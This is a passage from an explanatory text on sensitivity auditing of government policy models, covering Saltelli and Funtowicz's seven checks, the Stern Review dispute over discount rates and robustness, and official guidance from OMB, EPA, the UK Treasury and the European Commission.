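All these tests start from a model that somebody has already built. Andrea Saltelli and the philosopher of science Silvio Funtowicz proposed a broader check, called sensitivity auditing, for models that governments use to make policy. In Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Models Are Wrong*, they compare it to a tax audit, which comes after the accounts are finished and helps keep the people who prepared them honest. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out its seven rules, which amount to the following checks:

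1. Is the model more complicated than its purpose requires?
2. Which assumptions have the modellers left unstated or forgotten?
3. Has anyone exaggerated or played down the uncertainty?
4. Did the modellers test the sensitive assumptions before their critics did?
5. Can outsiders understand and replicate the work?
6. Does the model answer the right question, including for the people who stand to lose?
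7. Does the sensitivity analysis vary all the uncertain inputs together?

A Dutch case shows what the second check can find. The national public health institute calculated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110 nationwide. According to Saltelli and colleagues, researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind this figure and asked experts, including some from the institute, to rank them. The most influential was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had asked the institute to assume. The most doubtful assumptions came from other disciplines and entered the calculation as finished numbers, so varying the institute's own inputs would not have tested them.

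Some of this auditing could become more systematic if analysts' own choices were treated as uncertain inputs and varied together, as Saltelli, Breznau and colleagues (2025) propose in *The universe of uncertainty that didn't hide*. They apply this approach to a study in which many research teams analysed the same data and reached different results.

Saltelli and Funtowicz admit that opponents of regulation could use an audit as a pretext for delay. Looking for exaggerated or understated uncertainty can also turn into an accusation of bad faith. PLOS's *whether environmental modellers are wrong* reasonably objects that scientists may leave out some uncertainties because they lack computing power, time or statistical expertise. An auditor can usually show that an input range is too narrow without knowing why somebody chose it.

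### The Stern Review

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the UK government put the cost of strong action at about 1 per cent of world GDP a year, and the cost of inaction at 5 per cent or more. Its preferred discount rate was 1.4 per cent, much lower than in traditional models. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes Nordhaus blaming the review's conclusions on "an extreme assumption about discounting".

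After Nordhaus's criticism, Stern's team published a sensitivity analysis in a technical annex and argued that it showed the Review's findings were robust. Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres disagreed in their 2010 paper "Sensitivity analysis didn't help". They reconstructed the annex's analysis and found that it had left out some combinations of assumptions, and that the estimated loss of GDP was very uncertain. In Saltelli's summary, Stern acknowledged that the assumptions had an important effect, but should have admitted that changing them changes everything a great deal.

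Saltelli and d'Hombres criticised Nordhaus on the same grounds. Both sides relied on highly uncertain numbers to compare costs and benefits over two centuries. Anderson and colleagues add that participants in the wider debate changed only one input at a time, so their sensitivity analyses could not support their conclusions.

Saltelli and Funtowicz also accuse the Review of false precision. It estimated that by 2100 climate change could push 145 to 220 million more people in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa below $2 a day. That range extends only about 20 per cent either side of its midpoint, even though the number depends on a century of growth, politics and technology.

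Stern's team had already replied to earlier critics that risk and the possibility of irreversible damage can matter as much as the discount rate. They also said they had warned in the Review against taking its modelled losses literally, and they thought the critics focused too much on cost-benefit analysis.

The warning is a fair defence against the charge of false precision, but it weakens the claim that the numbers were robust. Saltelli and d'Hombres showed that the estimated size of the loss depends heavily on the assumptions, but this doesn't settle whether to act. A loss of either 5 or 20 per cent of GDP would justify spending 1 per cent to prevent it. The case for action fails only if some plausible assumption makes the damage avoided worth less than the cost.

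The choice of discount rate can change the answer. Suppose $1 spent now prevents $10 of damage a century from now. The prevented damage is worth $2.49 today at 1.4 per cent, but only 52 cents at 3 per cent. The switch point, where the benefit equals the $1 spent, is about 2.3 per cent. The economist Partha Dasgupta, another critic of the Review, concluded that its call for strong and immediate action followed more from its position on fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate. Sampling the climate inputs more thoroughly would not have resolved that disagreement.

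### What official guidance requires

US agencies analyse regulations under OMB's Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but an executive order in January 2025 told OMB to restore the 2003 version. Under the 2003 text, which Saltelli quotes, agencies should examine how their results vary with plausible changes in assumptions, data and methods. They can also look for switch points, where the net benefit changes sign. The circular notes that analysts usually change one assumption at a time, but it allows them to vary several together. It requires a formal treatment of uncertainty only for major rules above $1 billion a year.

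EPA's 2009 guidance on environmental models sets a higher standard. Saltelli and colleagues report that EPA prefers methods that account for interactions between inputs and test each input while all the others vary too. Under OMB's restored 1992 circular, analysts of federal spending programmes should vary the major assumptions and recalculate the net benefit.

In its Green Book, the UK Treasury has long asked departments to raise early cost estimates to correct for optimism, test the most important inputs and calculate switching values. It treats Monte Carlo simulation as an option for proposals with several large uncertainties. In a June 2025 review, the Treasury found that officials still put too much weight on benefit-cost ratios, and it promised a shorter, clearer Green Book.

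The European Commission's 2015 guidelines went further in describing how to run a simulation. *Present challenges in sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli 2016) lists their six steps. After choosing one output, and before drawing any samples, the analysts discuss with outsiders which inputs may matter and then have outsiders review the input distributions. The guidelines recommend sensitivity auditing when the people affected disagree about the nature of the problem, and warn against "quantification at all costs" when there are too few data for a meaningful prediction.
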